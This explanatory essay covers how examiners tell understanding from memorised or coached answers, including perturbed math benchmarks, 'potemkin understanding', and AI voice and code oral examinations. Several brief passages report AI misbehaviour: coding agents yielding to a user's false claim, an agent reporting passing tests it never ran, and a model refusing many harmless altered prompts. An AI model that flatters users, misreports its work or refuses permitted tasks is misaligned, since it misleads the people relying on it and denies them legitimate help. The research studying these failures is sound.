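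MATH-Perturb also provides a check on the formula, because it draws some problems from MATH's training set and others from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a mathematics model, scored 32.3% on the original training problems but only 7.3% on their simple variants, which gives a memorised share of 27%. It scored 5.2% on the original test problems and 7.8% on their simple variants, which gives a share slightly below zero. The estimate is therefore clearly positive where memorisation is most likely and close to zero where it is least likely, at least when the variants are about as hard as the originals.

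Supplying the original solution can help or hurt someone answering a changed question. When Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem with its solution, nearly all did better on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the solution helped with some problems and misled the models on others, so most models improved by less than five points.

### Whether current models still lose accuracy

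*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of AIME competition problems, leaving the problems essentially the same. The leading models lost little accuracy, except for Claude, which refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Refusals count as failures on such a test, but they aren't evidence of memorised answers. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

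*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test of irrelevant clauses in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were not public, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. With these, accuracy fell by about as much as in the 2024 result. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept a remark that a worker had taken unpaid leave in an earlier month, but rejected one that gave last month's sale price, because a reasonable reader might use it. On the remaining 117, accuracy fell by no more than two points.

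Much of the original drop may therefore have come from ambiguous questions. But a language model did the filtering, and it may have removed the clauses most likely to mislead other language models. The kiwi problem is also hard to call ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

Models still struggle when a question's conditions or task change, although most of the evidence comes from older or smaller models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 4,473 altered questions made from the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models handled rewording well, but all four did badly on questions with an impossible premise because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

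*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the people and things in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions about the text. When the replacement changed the right answer, all nine models did significantly worse. When the answer stayed the same, the changes in score ranged from a drop of 6 points to a gain of 1.5. This suggests that the models' memories of the real people and things interfered with their reading of the documents.

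In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems by giving the model the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. The effect on 20 open models varied widely. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 75% to 60.5% on problems that mix mathematics with common sense, while Gemma3-27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on AIME problems from 2025. Some of the reversed AIME problems were probably easier, perhaps because a number from the question is easier to guess than a competition answer. A model's overall score could also stay similar even when the set of problems it solved changed a lot. Many models that solved problems with new names and numbers still failed on the reversed versions of the same problems.

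### Keystone questions

An examiner wouldn't need all these variations if a few well-chosen questions could establish understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless ways that are possible in theory. For example, a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples will reveal the mistake.

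Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a rule that classifies every possible example as valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct. A *keystone set* is a smallest possible set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would answer entirely correctly. Such a set can test people's understanding only because people misunderstand a concept in few ways. A model may have misunderstandings that no person has, and some of these may produce the right answer to every keystone question. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*.

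They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, they asked it to use the concept in three ways:

- In classifying examples, the models scored 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as guessing. With two possible answers, that is an error rate of about 27%.
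- When asked to produce an example that met certain constraints, they failed 40% of the time.
- When asked to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, they also failed 40% of the time.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards identified the error. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that an explanation can replace many unasked questions, but relying on one is therefore risky with models like GPT-4o.

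One objection is that defining a concept is too easy to serve as a keystone on its own, since a teacher would also want to see a student use the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer keystone sets by also requiring several correct classifications. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right.

Another objection is that people who can define a concept might also fail these tasks. The researchers reply with examples that, in their judgement, anyone who understood the concept would get right. Giving a group of people the same test would have provided much stronger evidence, especially for the psychology questions, where experts had to judge whether posts from an internet forum showed a particular bias.

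A second, automatic test asked models to answer questions about a concept and then grade their own answers. The average score was 0.62 on the same scale from perfect to guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower limit, because a model that misjudges its own correct answer has also shown a misunderstanding. But a model can misjudge an answer through a slip in reasoning, as people do. Their separate measure of self-contradiction ranks the models very differently, so the two tests probably measure different weaknesses. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09 for self-contradiction and 0.86 on the automatic test, while GPT-4o scored 0.64 and 0.46. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

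Later work suggests that models' failures also follow a pattern. Zhao and colleagues found that the problems models solved in the original form but not in reverse overlapped much more within a family of models than between families. An examiner who knows where one model fails might therefore be able to build a keystone set for others in its family.

### Counting the ways to fail

The number of probes an examiner needs depends on how many kinds of failure are possible. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions about a concept. If people misunderstand it in only three ways, and each way produces at least one wrong answer, three questions are enough to catch all of them, and one may be enough. If any pattern of answers is possible, there are 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, wrong patterns, and the examiner has to ask all 20 questions because an examinee could be wrong only on a question that was left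 out.

Few examiners need to find every isolated mistake. Suppose an examinee has one serious weakness and gets half of the questions that test it wrong. With seven such questions, the chance of answering them all correctly is below 1%. If the examiner doesn't know whether the weakness involves wording, numbers, conditions or the task, seven questions of each kind make 28. Choosing the kind at random each time would take 35 questions to reach the same 1% limit, because some kinds might come up too rarely. If all 28 questions changed only the numbers, an examinee with any of the other three weaknesses would always pass.

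The helper can also prepare for new kinds of question. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model on reversed problems improved its results on several mathematics benchmarks. Once a kind of change is well known, a model may pass a test that uses it only because the developers trained the model on that change. However, a model that can solve unfamiliar problems in both directions has learned more than a list of answers.

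## Oral examinations of work that may not be the examinee's own

An examiner can use submitted work to ask questions that no published collection contains. In two recent trials, AI systems questioned students about work they had handed in.

### A voice examiner at New York University

Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos taught a course on managing AI products at New York University. Students handed in thoughtful project reports, but many could not explain a single decision from them in class. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe the AI examiner they built in response. It talks to each student about their project, using a summary of it, and then about one of eight cases from the course.

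| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Examiner's question turns per student | 17 | 30 |
| Turns with several questions at once | 31% | 11% |
| Grading cost per student | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Exact agreement among graders, before discussion | 29% | 49% |
| Exact agreement among graders, after discussion | 74% | 86% |
| Students who said it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
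| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |

Three language models graded each transcript separately, then read one another's reasons and revised their scores. Agreement after this revision is limited evidence that the scores are correct, because models that have seen each other's scores may converge on the same mistake. The teachers also graded the first 36 examinations. The instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the passages the other models quoted, the instructor accepted most of the stricter marks. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this comparison informal and do not claim that the grades match expert judgement.

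A $99 monthly subscription covered the speech, so the table shows only the cost of grading. The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams* gave an early figure of 42 cents per student. At full price, a 30-minute examination would cost about $3.40, or 11 cents a minute. The examiner asked about one question a minute, so each extra probe would cost about 11 cents, and the student's time and stamina would limit the number of probes before money did.

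Two of the system's faults would have helped a coached student. The first was how it chose cases. The instructions told the AI to pick one at random, but in the first six days it picked the same case in six of seven examinations. After the teachers removed that case, it picked another in 14 of 22. A helper who prepared only the first case would have covered 86% of the early case discussions, compared with 12.5% if the AI had drawn fairly from all eight cases. In the spring, ordinary code drew the case, and no case came up in more than 22% of examinations. NYU Stern, the university's business school, says the current system fixes each student's topics before the call.

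The second fault was asking several questions at once. The graders had instructions to assess only the parts a student answered, which is fair to an honest student but lets a coached one choose a question with a stored answer. If 60% of questions have stored answers, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. In the spring, a program detected most of the turns with several questions and made the AI ask a single question instead.

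Other faults mainly hurt honest students. The AI changed the wording when students asked it to repeat a question, and it asked "Are you there?" when they went silent. Students found its voice, cloned from a professor's conference speech, aggressive. According to Fortune (2026), it gives clues to students who stumble. That may help a nervous student recover, but it can also give a coached student information they lack.

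### Questions about a student's own program

The NYU examiner could not see the students' work. Sarne and colleagues tested an AI examiner that had each operating systems student's code and quoted lines from it. The examiner conducted 546 sittings at an average cost of no more than $1.37.

The results suggest that the oral examination measured something the code did not show. In one exercise, more than 99% of the submitted programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on automatic tests, while the same students' oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. In the main analysis, oral scores had almost no correlation with the quality of the code (−0.07) but a moderate correlation with students' grades across their degree (0.42). Part of the correlation with grades may reflect fluency, since students who typed longer answers scored higher, but controlling for length reduced it only slightly, to 0.35. No human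 examiner graded the same students.

A single sitting was still an unreliable basis for a grade, since students' scores on two different exercises correlated at only 0.31. Sarne and colleagues cite a similar figure, 0.34, for pairs of five-minute examinations by human staff in another course. Some of the variation is probably real, because a student may understand one program better than another.

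Many students whose programs work still answer simple questions about them incorrectly. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed automatically generating questions about specific parts of a student's code. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) tried this in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*. About 90% of the students solved the programming task, but 27% of students got at least one deliberately simple question about their program wrong. An examiner who treated one wrong answer as proof of coaching would accuse about a quarter of such a class.

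The examiner can make mistakes too. *AutoMCQ* (2025), a system that generates multiple-choice questions about students' code, warns students that its questions may be wrong and lets them report errors. Its developers use it only for practice. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) proposes checking students' answers against facts that a separate program extracts from the code, so that the grade doesn't depend on a language model's interpretation of the code.

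### Questioning an AI model about its own answer

Researchers have also questioned AI models about their own writing. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had models write an explanation of a topic, write questions based on it, and then answer those questions. The models did worse than their detailed explanations suggested. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly found that models often define a concept correctly but fail to use it.

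*Coding Triangle* (2025) asked a DeepSeek model whether its own programs were correct. The model's judgments were more accurate on the hardest problems, which the paper took as a sign that the model can recognise its mistakes. But most of its programs for hard problems may have been wrong, in which case a model that usually answers "wrong" would score well even if it couldn't tell which programs were correct.

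In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, an experiment closer to an oral examination, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had one language model interview six others. The interviewer altered existing test questions, gave feedback on the answers and asked follow-up questions about them.

More recent tests examine coding agents, AI systems that edit and run programs. In one test from *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In six exchanges each, Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash always went along with the false claim without pointing out the contradiction, while Claude Code and the models Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Pressing an examinee with a false claim is a natural way to test understanding, but an AI that gives in may be too agreeable rather than ignorant.

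In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), simulated users questioned GPT-6.1 Sol about its work on real software. In one session, the model explained that a program had exposed a username because it looked for a folder name written with forward slashes, while Windows uses backslashes. When the user then asked about the changed code, the model said it had proposed a repair but not yet made one. These are good answers, but they come from a few sessions that the researchers selected.

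None of these experiments gave a model a hidden store of prepared answers, so they don't measure how many probes defeat an answer tree. They also provide little evidence about authorship, because a model that can read a program can often explain it whether or not it wrote it.

### Making a follow-up from the last answer

Suppose an examinee has submitted the program that finds a name in an alphabetical list. Asked why the program can discard half of the list at each step, the examinee replies that the names are in order, so the discarded half cannot contain the target. The examiner can build on this reply in several ways:

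- **Change an assumption.** Ben and Finn have swapped places, so the list is now Ana, Finn, Cleo, Dan, Eva, Ben, Gus. Which names can the program still find? (Only Ana, Dan and Gus.)
- **Ask for a consequence.** If each step discards half of the names, how many does the program have to look at in a list of 1,000? (At most ten.)
- **Return to an earlier claim.** The examinee said that the discarded half cannot contain the target. When the program looks for Cleo in the altered list, where does that go wrong? (At the second step, where it compares Cleo with Finn and keeps only Ana.)

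The first question is hard to answer from a general explanation. An examinee might guess that the program misses only Ben and Finn, but it also misses Cleo and Eva, which are in their usual places. There are 21 ways to swap two of the seven names, and the examiner can check any answer by running the program. But someone who has learned to trace the program by hand can answer all 21 versions, so the third question, about how the result bears on the examinee's own explanation, is useful.

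The same approach works in other subjects. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends asking what breaks if a definition loses one of its conditions, which examples lie at the boundary of a theorem's conditions, and how to repair a failed argument. Engelhardt listens for whether students explain the purpose of a line of code, such as bringing Newton's second law into the simulation, or merely read it out, as in "sets v equal to v plus a times dt". Engelhardt also removes all comments from the code beforehand so that students can't read an explanation off the screen.

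The helper can steer a follow-up based on the last answer by putting an interesting detail in the stored reply, hoping the examiner will ask about it. The examiner can avoid this by introducing a new example, such as the altered list, or by going back to something the examinee said several questions earlier.

### Three unrelated questions or one chain

After each reply, an examiner can press further on the same point or move to a new one, as the AI examiner in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) does. With only three probes, this choice matters a lot.

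Assume that the helper's coverage is 60% for opening questions, 30% for the first follow-up and 10% for the second. These figures are illustrative, but coverage usually falls with depth, as it did for stored chatbot replies. The later percentages apply only if the examinee has had a stored answer to every question so far. The survival probabilities are then

- three unrelated opening questions: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%
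- two openings, one of them with a follow-up: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 10.8%
- one chain of three: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.8%.

A coached examinee therefore survives the chain only one-twelfth as often as the three unrelated questions.

The advantage depends on coverage falling at each step, as it does when preparation is shallow. Suppose instead that the work has ten parts, and the examinee has studied six thoroughly and ignored the other four. The examinee can still answer 60% of opening questions, but also has a 60% chance of surviving a whole chain, because they can answer every follow-up about a part they studied. Three questions about different parts reduce survival to 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or 16.7%, because they are likely to reach a part the examinee skipped.

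A chain can also be unfair to an honest solver who has forgotten the part it covers. Suppose each opening question has a 10% chance of landing on a forgotten part, and the solver can answer every question except those about forgotten parts. The table uses the original 60%, 30% and 10% for the coached examinee and assumes that one who runs out of stored answers gets the rest of the chain wrong.

| | Three unrelated questions | One chain of three |
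|---|---|---|
| Every answer must be right: coached examinee passes | 21.6% | 1.8% |
| Every answer must be right: honest solver fails | 27.1% | 10% |
| One mistake is acceptable: coached examinee passes | 64.8% | 18% |
| One mistake is acceptable: honest solver fails | 2.8% | 10% |

Accepting one mistake protects the honest solver only when the questions are unrelated, because in a chain one lapse spoils all three answers. It is better to give anyone who fails the chain a second chain about a different part of the work. If the two results are independent, the honest solver fails both only 1% of the time, and the coached examinee passes at least one 3.6% of the time.

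Sarne and colleagues' system spreads its three questions across different files and kinds of topic, so it rarely pursues one answer for long. The NYU examinations, with 17 to 30 question turns, were long enough for at least five chains of three questions. For larger classes, Engelhardt suggests five-minute examinations on two of five areas, without telling students in advance which two. A helper who had prepared four of the five areas would cover both 60% of the time, and one who had prepared three would cover both 30% of the time.

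The examiner can also ask for an account of the whole work. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which questions developers about changes they made with coding agents, gives its top score only to answers that explain several mechanisms and cover much of the change. Asking for an overview tests more of the work than a narrow question does, but a helper would also prepare an overview first.

### Passing by live relay

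An examinee who relays the questions to someone else will pass all of these examinations if that person is good enough. The simplest relay is Block's two-way radio, through which the other person hears each question and answers it.

Block also imagines a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move in the second game, then plays the second grandmaster's reply in the first game, and so on. The two games are identical, so Jones always scores one point out of two, either by winning one and losing the other or by drawing both. He needs no knowledge of chess strategy to get this result, which would be remarkable for a beginner. Shieber describes a similar "man-in-the-middle attack", in which a program passes one Turing Test by acting as the judge in another at the same time.

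Asking more questions or deeper ones doesn't help against an examinee who relays them to an expert. If the expert answers 99% of questions correctly, an examinee who repeats those answers gets through 44 probes 64% of the time, as often as the expert would in person. The examiner has to stop the two from communicating, just as Jones would have nothing to copy if the two games took place on different days.

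Neither trial could rule out a relay. NYU's students took the examination at home and filmed themselves, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they could not reliably detect a second AI feeding answers through a headset. Sarne and colleagues used a locked-down computer in a room with two cameras but no staff. The instructor watched about five minutes of each hour of recordings and saw no violations, which is weak evidence that there were no brief or well-hidden ones. When the examinee is an AI, the examiner has to control whether it can contact other models or people.

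### Understanding a solution without having found it

An examinee may also pass honestly after learning the solution from a helper. A student whose AI wrote the name-search program could study the code until the question about Ben and Finn was easy. Passing would then be good evidence that the student understands the program now, but no evidence that the student wrote it or could write another.

Many teachers are happy with this outcome. Engelhardt says of students who rehearse with an AI until they can answer live questions, "The workaround is the work." Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a student who can answer arbitrary follow-ups has learned the material. This is reasonable if the course permits AI and aims to teach understanding. But passing such an exam doesn't show who made a discovery, or whether the examinee can solve the next problem alone.

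Sarne and colleagues therefore recorded authorship separately, by judging whether students talked about the code as its author would. The system accepted one student as the author of code that looked machine-generated, because the student explained it well enough to score 92. Another student could not explain a line in the program they had submitted, and then said they had not written it. The system recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of 461 sittings. It passed these judgements to staff without changing any grades, which was sensible because nobody had tested how accurate they were.

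An examinee can prepare fairly easily for questions about how they found the solution. The helper can supply a story about early mistakes and abandoned ideas, and its facts stay the same whatever the examiner asks first. Records made during the work are harder to invent. *Low-Cost Assays* compares a coding agent's final report with its command log, which can reveal that the agent reported passing tests it never ran. An examiner can tell from such a log that an agent wrote a program, but not whether it worked out the idea or had seen it before.

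Failing doesn't prove that somebody else did the work, either. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study, from before students had tools like ChatGPT, in which about a third of beginners with working programs struggled to explain them.

### The conditions behind the count

The storage and sampling counts assume that the helper's work ends before the first question. Cutting off outside help does not ensure this, because students who have already taken the examination can describe it to those who haven't. NYU's examinations ran for nine days, and Sarne and colleagues gave students at least three weeks for each exercise. Students who went later in the Sarne trial did not score higher overall, so there was no sign that such reports helped much.

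The counts also assume that the examinee cannot avoid a question. Sarne and colleagues let each student exchange one question for another of the same difficulty. With 60% coverage and three unrelated questions, a coached examinee who exchanged the first question without a prepared answer would get through all three 47.5% of the time instead of 21.6%. The transcript records the request, so a grader could take it into account.

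Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Two independent attempts at the same three-question examination would give the coached examinee a 38.5% chance of passing at least once. In the operating systems course, students could ask to retake an examination, and those who did typically scored 11 points higher. Some may have learned more in between, but students with unluckily low scores were also the most likely to try again.

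Finally, honest solvers must be able to show what they know. One international student at NYU said that the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than knowing the material. If stress, language or lack of time makes honest solvers miss as many questions as coached examinees do, extra probes cannot tell the two groups apart.
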